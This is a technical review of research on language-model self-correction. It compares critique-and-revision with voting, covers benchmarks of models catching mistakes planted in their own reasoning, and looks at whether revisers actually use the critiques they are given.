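| Problems | GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition problems), 150 from each | MATH-500 and four sets of competition problems |
| Revision method | One draft, then three rounds of critique and rewriting: 7 calls | Eight drafts, each with four rounds of continuing, critiquing and correcting, then a vote: 104 calls |
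| Baseline | Vote among as many answers as the same number of tokens allows | Vote among eight answers: 8 calls |
| Revision against baseline | 3.6 to 6.3 points behind | 4.5 to 12.5 points ahead on average |

Most of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques, and estimated what voting would score with the same number of tokens. Bilal and colleagues held the number of initial drafts at eight but let the revision method use far more computation, and they state that this is not an equal-budget comparison. If sampling eight answers takes eight times as much computation as sampling one, their compute figures imply that revision used about 6 times as much as voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 34 times as much with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

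Bilal and colleagues' weakest model also started from a suspiciously low score. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 26% of MATH-500 right in one attempt, 29% with eight votes and 58% after revision. In Mirzaei's study, a model of the same family and size got about 47% right in one attempt and 58% with eight votes. The prompts and questions differed, so the match at 58% may be a coincidence, but most of the gain from revision may be accuracy that the model could have reached with a better first prompt. When Bilal and colleagues left out the critiques, the model still got 55.6% right after revision, which preserved nearly all of the gain.

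All four models improved, so their result doesn't depend on that model alone. They also report that extra answers tend to repeat the same few lines of reasoning, which is a reason to expect the gains from voting to level off. On one set of competition problems, raising the number of samples from 2 to 32 increased the number of distinct approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5. Mirzaei's voting curves flatten too. Revision could therefore still beat voting at very large budgets, but showing this would take a vote among roughly a hundred plain answers, which neither study ran.

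In Mirzaei's study, three rounds of Self-Refine critique and rewriting ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single attempt in five of the six combinations of model and problem set, while using roughly five or six times as many tokens. Voting raised accuracy in those runs and so outscored revision. The gaps are fairly small for a sample of 150 questions, and only two of the study's 36 comparisons across all methods remain significant under its strictest statistical correction.

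In a related test that bears on best-of-N, Mirzaei drew eight answers and either let the model pick the best or kept the most common one. Letting the model pick was worse in all six settings, by 17.3 points in one, though at 7 billion parameters the gap was at most 2 points and could have been chance. The gap was smaller there because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. When its pick differed from the most common answer and one of them was right, the most common answer was still right at least two thirds of the time.

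These results cover small models and problems with a single checkable answer. Such problems allow majority voting, which can't choose among eight essays. A developer who wants better essays has to compare revision with picking the draft a scorer rates highest, and Mirzaei notes that revision may do better in that comparison.

### Newer models on puzzles and expert questions

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on several kinds of task. One was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Another was the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The repair and damage rates below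 are calculated from the study's counts of changed answers.

| Model | SAT, before → after | r | d | HLE, before → after | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
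| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Without outside feedback, the models corrected at least half of their errors on the puzzles and hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. This is a real change from the 2023 results.

On the expert questions, accuracy also rose for every model, but four of the five changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11% right, which is 22 questions if the set had 200, as the percentages suggest. It kept 5 of those, lost 17 and gained 22 others. The study reports damage as a share of all questions, which makes it look small because so few answers were right at the start. If a developer marked Haiku's revisions as the better answers in preference pairs, about 44% of the pairs that differed in correctness would favour the wrong answer, even though its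 score rose.

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the models revised their puzzle answers directly but wrote a critique first on HLE. The researchers also didn't test whether using the same compute for more attempts would have done as well. Only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains on HLE were statistically significant.

A third test, on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, offers better evidence that the task itself matters. The benchmark contains many different reasoning tasks, and the researchers had two strong models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each. Average gains from revision were larger on tasks with more verifiable answers (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those that needed more reasoning (0.54). Scores on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, rose little or fell.

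Some models revise too readily, regardless of the draft's quality. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved.

Gemini Pro gained less than the others on most tasks. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, leaving less for a second pass to fix. Two other studies support the idea that revision can happen inside a single answer. One of them, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), reports that even models not specially trained to reason can recover from errors that researchers insert into their intermediate steps.

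Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. Researchers planted errors in the reasoning of R1 models, which work this way, on GSM8K problems. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in 55% to 78% of cases the final answer was right even though the error stayed uncorrected in the written reasoning. Explicit corrections appeared in under 6%. For such models, the score "before revision" already includes some revision, so a small gain afterwards doesn't show that they can't correct themselves.

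### Flaws a model can see, recompute or look up

A simple model of revision explains much of this pattern. Suppose that all questions are equally hard for the model, so that any fresh attempt is right with probability a. After reading its draft, the model starts again on a fraction w of its wrong answers and a fraction v of its right ones, and keeps the rest. The repair rate is then r = wa and the damage rate is d = v(1 - a). Putting these into the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 - a)r - ad, gives

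a(1 - a)(w - v)

Starting again improves accuracy only if the model does it more often on wrong answers than on right ones (w > v), however often it starts again overall. The gain is largest when about half the first answers are right, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

The formula overestimates the gain because wrong answers cluster on the hard questions. With GPT-3.5's starting score on GSM8K and perfect detection of errors (w = 1, v = 0), it predicts a gain of 18 points from one fresh attempt. Huang and colleagues used the answer key to detect errors and measured a gain of 8.4 points after up to two rounds.

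Claude Haiku's results on HLE look much like those of a model answering again without seeing its first answers. Answering every question afresh would have corrected 11% of its wrong answers and lost 89% of its right ones. In fact, it corrected 12% and lost 77%. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell further than re-answering can explain, since answering every question afresh would have kept it near 76%. The instruction to find problems must have pushed the model away from answers it would otherwise have chosen again. Revision can also do better than re-answering from the original prompt if the revision prompt contains something the original left out, as happened with the weak drafting prompts.

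The question for any task is then how the model could tell a wrong answer from a right one.

In some tasks, a model can find flaws by comparing the text with what the task requires, without solving the task again. Such flaws include a rude reply, a missing concept, a variable called x, and instructions for theft. This is probably why harmlessness scores rose so easily in the Constitutional AI experiment. Huang and colleagues likewise note that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate but may struggle to spot errors in their reasoning. Speeding up code falls between these two cases. A nested loop is visible, but finding a faster method takes further thought, and the gains on that task were modest.

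A model can usually find an arithmetic error only by working the problem out again. Madaan and colleagues point out that the mistake may be in a single line of reasoning that otherwise looks consistent. Because the same model redoes the calculation, often with the faulty version in its context, it may repeat the mistake.

A geometry problem that Bilal and colleagues present as a success shows how poor such a check can be. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly found an angle in a triangle to be 28°. Its critique brought in a right angle that the problem doesn't mention and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The correction ignored that equation and rebuilt the argument by treating the wrong pair of angles as equal, but it still ended at 28°. Both the draft and the revision count as correct when scored on their final answers, but a model trained on the full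 text of the revision would learn from a worse argument than the draft's.

SAT puzzles also require calculation, so calculation alone isn't the obstacle. Checking a SAT assignment is short and mechanical, and it differs enough from the search that produced the assignment that a mistake in the search is unlikely to recur in the check. The natural way to check a word problem, by contrast, is to solve it again.

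Factual questions give the model even less to check its answer against. If it misremembers a person's birthplace, it can't find the right one by rereading the sentence or reasoning about it, and any doubts it raises come from the same memory as the error. Breaking a long answer into separate claims can help, because the model may recall a fact when asked directly about one politician that it missed when writing a list of them. If the model never learned the fact, it has to consult an outside source.

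## Whether a model notices planted mistakes in its own text

A model that leaves its wrong answer unchanged may lack the knowledge to spot the error, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Comparing scores before and after revision doesn't show which is the case. This matters because a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn more, while one that fails to use it might need only a different prompt.

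### One mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; revised August 2026) puts the same mistake in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently knows enough to correct it.

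Tsui counts a mistake as corrected if the model ends with the right answer, and defines the blind spot as

1 - (share corrected as the model's own) / (share corrected as the user's)

If a model corrects 20% of the mistakes in its own reply and 50% of the same mistakes in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 - 0.2/0.5, or 60%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects mistakes equally often in both places.

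The benchmark has three sets of mistakes. The first contains trivial slips, such as giving C as the letter after A. The second contains GSM8K solutions, each with one reasoning error inserted by GPT-4.1. The third contains errors that language models, though not necessarily the one under test, made on harder mathematics. Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning stage. The table gives their average results, including those for a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply.

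| Mistakes | Number | Corrected as the user's | Corrected as its own | Its own, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was smaller, at 41.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models Tsui tested. Oddly, that model did worst on the easiest set, where it corrected 99.7% of the trivial mistakes when they were the user's but 42.7% when they were its own.

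The two versions differ both in whose mistake it is and in whether the model is responding to a user's message or continuing its own half-written reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary these separately and limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation. Unlike the critique-and-revision loop, the benchmark never gives a new instruction to review the answer, so it measures whether a model interrupts itself unprompted.

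### Getting a model to look

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. This is strong evidence that the models could already correct these mistakes. The evidence for "Wait" as a remedy is weaker because every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the results can't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer, as GPT-3.5 often did when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems.

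Tsui blames the training data for this blind spot. The median example in the usual supervised fine-tuning datasets contains no words such as "wait", "however" or "hold on", probably because people prefer polished answers. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning traces, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

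Part of that fall occurred because the blind spot is measured relative to how often the model corrects the user's mistakes, and that rate dropped. On word problems, the fine-tuned model corrected 36.3% of its own mistakes, up from 1.9%, but only 55.6% of the user's, down from 65.2%. Its blind spot was 35%. If it had kept correcting the user's mistakes at the earlier rate, the blind spot would have been 44%, which is still a large improvement.

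If Tsui is right about the cause, training a model to imitate finished revisions won't remove the blind spot, because the training data never shows a mistake followed by its correction. The first stage of Constitutional AI trains the model this way.

Reasoning models, which do train on such sequences, showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the mistakes in its own reply with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. The 64.5% average therefore applies to models, or modes, that answer directly. A model with almost no blind spot can still miss many mistakes. On the harder mathematics, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek's R1 had almost no blind spot because it corrected 49% of the mistakes in either position.

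Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal activations of two small models. Averaged over many mistakes, the difference in activations between the two versions gives a direction that tracks whose turn the text is in. Subtracting that direction while Llama-3.1-8B processed a mistake in its own reply raised correction on word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model still corrected far more of the user's mistakes (65.2%), so this direction explains only part of the gap. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word must work mostly in some other way.

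Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the matrices that describe how each generation step passes a disturbance on. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is roughly the factor by which repeated application stretches a disturbance, so errors die out when ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and they report values of 1.22 and 1.31 for two models with large blind spots and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with small ones.

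There are good reasons to doubt this account. The proof treats a mistake in the model's reply as a disturbance and a mistake in the user's message as ordinary input, but both are text in the network's context, so the proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain. The theory also holds that a word like "Wait" works if its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 - ρ)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1.3 that threshold is -0.13, which any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous once ρ reaches 1, which is where they predict a blind spot. They match Tsui's result for "Wait" by using ρ = 0.95, where they predict no blind spot. Their data are also questionable. The blind spots they list for their four text models average about 36%, but their main table gives 64.5% for the same four without any correction, which is Tsui's average for 14 models.

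### When the prompt asks for a check

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested something closer to the critique step. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning, then told the model to audit that reasoning and name any errors. In other runs they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or a system memory entry. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

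At least one of these labels significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false arithmetic in its own reasoning but flagged it 87% of the time when it appeared as a memory entry. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, so drawing attention to the claim doesn't fully explain the gain. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the share of mistakes it flagged from 17% to 3%.

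But final accuracy did not change significantly. The models often recomputed the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. As in the gift-bag example, a poor critique can come before a correct revision. The rates don't describe ordinary use, since the researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted.

A developer could use this effect by having the model critique its draft in a new conversation, where the draft appears as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but does not measure whether it removes the blind spot. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model would point out more errors, but they don't show whether its revisions would improve.

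### Planted mistakes and real ones

Tsui also tested three small models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and problem set. The table compares two of the models across the different kinds of mistake, all placed in the user's message.

| Model | Trivial slips | Planted in word problems | Other models' real errors | Its own real errors |
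|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 65.2% | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 89.5% | 57.6% | 6.4% |

Some of the models' own errors were on olympiad problems, which are harder than the rest. Leaving out the two hardest sources raises the last column only to about 12%, so difficulty explains only part of the drop. The likelier reason is that the model could often have solved the problems with planted mistakes, whereas it had just failed to solve the ones with real mistakes.

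The test included only errors that the models had failed to correct in their own replies, so the 4.3% to 10.8% are errors they could have caught but didn't. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how often models fail to look for errors. Changing the speaker would not have led the models to correct the remaining errors, roughly nine in ten, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it for some other reason. A 10% repair rate is poor. A model that starts with 80% of its answers right and repairs a tenth of the rest would lose accuracy if it also changed more than 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

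Wu, Kapur and colleagues show in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) that learning to catch planted mistakes may not carry over to real ones. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the examples, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They tested the models on planted errors and on errors made by a copy trained only on correct examples.

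On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the real ones. On multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the real ones. The planted errors were realistic. In a check on the multiplication task, the program that generated them reproduced more than 95% of the real errors digit for digit. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition depends on the context in which a model makes an error. Their trained models sometimes pointed out a mistake and then repeated it, apparently because the same wrong step was still the most likely continuation. These findings are a reason for caution about Tsui's fine-tuning result, which Tsui measured only on mistakes the model had not made itself.

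The earlier finding that models can recover within a single answer also rests on planted mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* tested seven models. Each wrote the start of a solution, another model altered it, and the first continued from the altered text without being told of the change. In one case, the alteration changed a worker's overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. Llama-3.3-70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected itself. On GSM8K, the alterations lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 96.4% to 43.1%, but R1's only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The three smallest models scored about 10% with the alterations.

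The overtime slip contradicts a number in the question, so a model can catch it by rereading the question. The researchers warn that their alterations may be artificially easy to correct. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, whole chains of wrong reasoning produced by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Larger models of the same family were worse at judging these chains than at solving the problems from scratch, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the chains appeared in their own thinking. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models still scored well below their usual level.

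Real errors also change as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that the errors a strong model still makes lie deeper in its reasoning.

Planted faults aren't always easier, though. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark on tracing faults in data systems, GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones. Three models ranked in the same order on both kinds, although the real sample had only ten incidents and the planted and real faults were of different types. Planted mistakes may therefore show which model is better at finding errors, but they are a poor guide to how many real errors any model will find.

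### Finding, fixing and accepting

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested whether models could find real errors, separately from whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. People without special expertise marked the first wrong step in most of them and agreed almost perfectly. The best of five models, GPT-4, identified the right step or correctly reported no mistake in 52.9% of cases. When the models checked each step separately and at greater length, they reported more mistakes in solutions that had none.

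The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistake. The model discarded the wrong step, sampled a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. It also turned up to 11% of the right answers wrong, though some of those had rested on faulty reasoning. On the task with the most corrections, the method corrected 44% of wrong answers and turned 7% of right answers wrong, so by the break-even formula it helps only if the model starts below about 87% accuracy.

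Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. Their results support this, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the step to restart from. The models they tested are old, and newer ones are better at arithmetic and logic. However, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution.

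A model might also find a valid correction and refuse it because the draft is its own. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft decided, in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model saw the same draft and edit in a new conversation.

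Models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4%, so the test found no sign that models resist corrections to their own text. The 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, and Guey and Bougault note that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The fresh models' rejection rates also ranged from 9% to 44% depending on which model had written the drafts, while the rates for models judging their own drafts all stayed near 15%. Strict comparison models could therefore hide a small reluctance to accept corrections.

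When models did reject a fix to their own text, they objected to a flaw in the edit in 38 of 39 cases, rather than saying they liked the original. For example, one edit added a required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme. All four models were mid-range, because stronger models make too few mistakes on such instructions to test. The result may not extend to essays or arguments, where no program can confirm a fix and where models tend to favour their own writing when judging quality.

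## Whether revisions use the critiques that precede them

Models mostly accept a valid fix when given one. In the critique-and-revision loop, though, the model has only a written critique and must work out the fix itself. A good revision can also follow a mistaken critique, as in the theft example. To find out whether a critique helped, researchers therefore have to remove or replace it and keep everything else the same.

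### Four comparisons

Each comparison below tests a different explanation for an improvement.

| Critiqued revision compared with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| A direct revision, written from the draft alone | What the critique adds to a second look and an instruction to improve |
| A revision written after an irrelevant or false critique | Whether the content of the critique matters, or any criticism would do |
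| A revision written after an exactly correct critique | How much the critic's errors cost; any remaining failures are the reviser's |
| A fresh answer, written at the same cost | Whether criticising an attempt is better than simply trying again |

The comparison with a direct revision splits the total gain into two parts. If drafts score S₀ on average, direct revisions S_d and critiqued revisions S_c, then

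S_c - S₀ = (S_d - S₀) + (S_c - S_d)

The first bracket is the gain from revising at all, and the second is the gain from the critique. The difference between scores before and after revision gives only their sum.

### Revising without a critique

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022) compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written without one, using models of several sizes. The same preference model scored both sets for harmlessness. Critiqued revisions scored clearly higher for the smaller models but only slightly higher for the larger ones.

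The difference was probably small because, as in the theft example, the revision instruction already describes the change needed. A large model can find the harm while rewriting, but a small one may do better if it writes down the problem first. The preference model also may not have detected some of the benefit, since it was worse at telling good answers apart.

The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason holds only if the revisions depend on the critiques, and the near-equal scores cast doubt on this for large models.

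Researchers at OpenAI ran a similar comparison the same year on summaries of long passages. They had fine-tuned models to write summaries, critique and revise them, and predict both how helpful a critique was and whether a person would find fault with a summary. After each revision, the model kept whichever version it predicted people would find less fault with.

For large models, critiqued revisions were better than direct ones only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. This did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which took roughly the same computation. Writing eight direct revisions of one draft and keeping the best was a stronger alternative, and possibly better than using critiques. The results were too noisy to show which method is best, but they don't support spending extra computation on critiques.

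Small models gained little from either kind of revision. They did especially badly when they had to replace the original with a critiqued revision. This differs from the result on harmful prompts, perhaps because a small model can describe obvious harm more easily than it can find what a summary has left out.

The OpenAI researchers also found that, on summaries, the model's judgement of whether an answer had flaws was a better guide to quality than the critiques it could write. A model revising directly may therefore fix flaws it would never have mentioned in a critique. Something similar may explain why the weakest model in Bilal and colleagues' mathematics test kept nearly all its gain without critiques.

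### Critiques written for a different draft

Dropping the critique also shortens the text the model reads and removes a step of work. Replacing it with a critique of another draft keeps the added text and the extra step but makes the content useless. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran this test on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts under each condition, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the results. The drafts averaged 72.33 points.

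| Feedback given to the reviser | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120-billion-parameter model's critique of this draft | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The content of the critique clearly mattered when the critique was good. Of the trained critic's 2.78-point gain, 0.97 points came from revising at all and 1.81, about two thirds, came from the critique. With the untrained critic, about two thirds of the gain would have come without any critique. The untrained critic is probably closer to what a developer gets by prompting a model for criticism, because the trained one began as a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers then trained specifically to help this reviser.

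Revisions still improved slightly when the critique was written for a different draft. A small gain in score is therefore weak evidence that a critique was about the draft being revised.

An irrelevant critique is also easier to ignore than a plausible but false one. A reviser can dismiss a complaint that a business report lacks a love scene, but may act on a false claim that the report's total is wrong. The swapped critiques therefore show little about how much damage a plausible but false critique would do.

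### Critiques that are exactly right

Giving a reviser a correct critique separates its failures from the critic's. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with answers from o3, a strong OpenAI model, to 500 hard questions, many of them about code, mathematics or logic. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in these answers, one at a time. In one example, it removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database, so the instruction deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Two models then revised the faulty answers, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

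| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Every answer contained an error, so these are repair rates. (Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback, but the gap is similar.) The stronger model fixed most of the errors without feedback, so even perfect feedback could add little. The weaker model gained over 30 points but still failed about one time in five after receiving feedback that specified what to change.

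The tests with planted mistakes showed that real errors are harder to correct. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on their own wrong answers from nine tasks. For each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and wrote feedback on the mistake without revealing the answer. The model that had made the mistake then tried again, up to ten times. Models revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

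Detailed feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

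The GPQA result is striking because the questions have only four options, so a model that eliminated the rejected ones would reach the right answer by the fourth attempt. The researchers found that models often returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice tasks. When two Llama 4 models drew 25 answers and discarded any they had already tried, accuracy rose but did not reach the target.

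The researchers then used another model to sort the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds. This model attributed 64.6% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and 28.0% to poor feedback. It attributed all of the errors on AIME to a failure to use the feedback. The researchers call this "feedback resistance", a label that covers both ignoring the feedback and accepting that a step is wrong but being unable to correct it. The second problem is more likely on hard mathematics, and a better critic could help with it only by revealing more of the solution.

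To ensure accurate feedback, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used requirements that a program can check. Some tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular places, or a set number of sentences with limits on their wording. After each draft, the program reported every requirement the text still broke. The researchers gave 19 models 480 cases of each type, with up to eight revisions per case.

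The models met every requirement in 17.4% (Qwen3 1.7B) to 99.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of cases, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest current models can therefore act on an exact report almost every time, at least for requirements like these. The main experiments had no version without the reports, so they don't show how many cases the models would have solved unaided.

Bad first drafts only partly explained weaker models' failures. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both started from GLM's drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Llama did better with other models' drafts than with its own.

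To see where the revisions went wrong, the researchers kept the text the same and varied only how many words the report told the model to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words and add too few. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently closer to the requested change.

On word-count tasks, 84.8% of failed runs also repeated an earlier draft exactly, even though the program had reported what was wrong with it. Deleting the earlier conversation and keeping only the current draft and report raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new on its next attempt by 42 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. So for weak models, a better critic would leave much of the problem unsolved.

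### Trying again with and without advice

A critique also has to help more than simply trying again. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this while training Qwen3-4B on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) and doing simulated science experiments (SciWorld). A critic model read the first attempt and its official score, then gave one or two pieces of general advice. Qwen3-4B started the task again with that advice added to the original request or, in the control, without any advice. The researchers averaged the scores of eight new attempts in each condition.

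| Task and stage of training | Gain without advice | Gain with advice |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop, late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld, early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld, late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Both groups were fresh attempts, so the gap is good evidence that the advice helped. But the critic received the official score and instructions to treat it as correct, which makes this external feedback. A model criticising its own work without a score has much less information.

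The control is also weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues compared only averages, and the benefit of drawing eight answers comes from keeping the best one. The same model attempting the same task again should do about as well on average as it did the first time, however many attempts it makes. A best-of-eight comparison might still favour the critiques, which took little time to write (10 seconds of a 327-second training step on WebShop). But the OpenAI result on summaries shows that a large average advantage may not hold once the alternative also includes choosing among several attempts.

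Following bad critiques can make a model perform worse. When Li and colleagues stopped updating the critic while the model kept learning, the final score on SciWorld was 68.6, compared with 82.9 when the critic kept learning too and 79.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning and no critic. They suspect that the outdated critic increasingly gave redundant or misdirected advice, which the model relied on too much. The harm depended on the task, since scores on WebShop and a search task were still at least slightly higher than without a critic.

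### Whether the reviser follows the critique

Li and colleagues also had another model check whether each new attempt fixed the problem raised in the critique. The share of attempts that fixed it rose from about 75% early in training to more than 90% later. They didn't check how often attempts made without a critique fixed the same problems, so some of these fixes might have happened anyway.

Kim and colleagues built a similar check into the critic's training. Developers usually reward a critic either for critiques that look good or for improvements in the revised answer. The first method can reward sensible advice that the reviser can't carry out, and the second can reward useless advice if the reviser improves the answer for other reasons.

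Their alternative, TAIScore, uses a judge model that reads the request, draft, critique and revision together. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, whether that weakness improved, and whether everything stayed true to the request. It then gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward.

During training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same model revises the draft after each. If the four resulting scores are r₁ to r₄, critique i receives a training signal of

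A_i = (r_i - mean) / (standard deviation)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the four scores. Training makes critiques with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The draft and the reviser are the same throughout, so the differences within a group come from the critiques and from chance in writing the revisions.

The researchers judged the critic and reviser together because of a test on 1,000 writing prompts. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the same reviser did not follow them any more closely on average. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, and improved the answers more.

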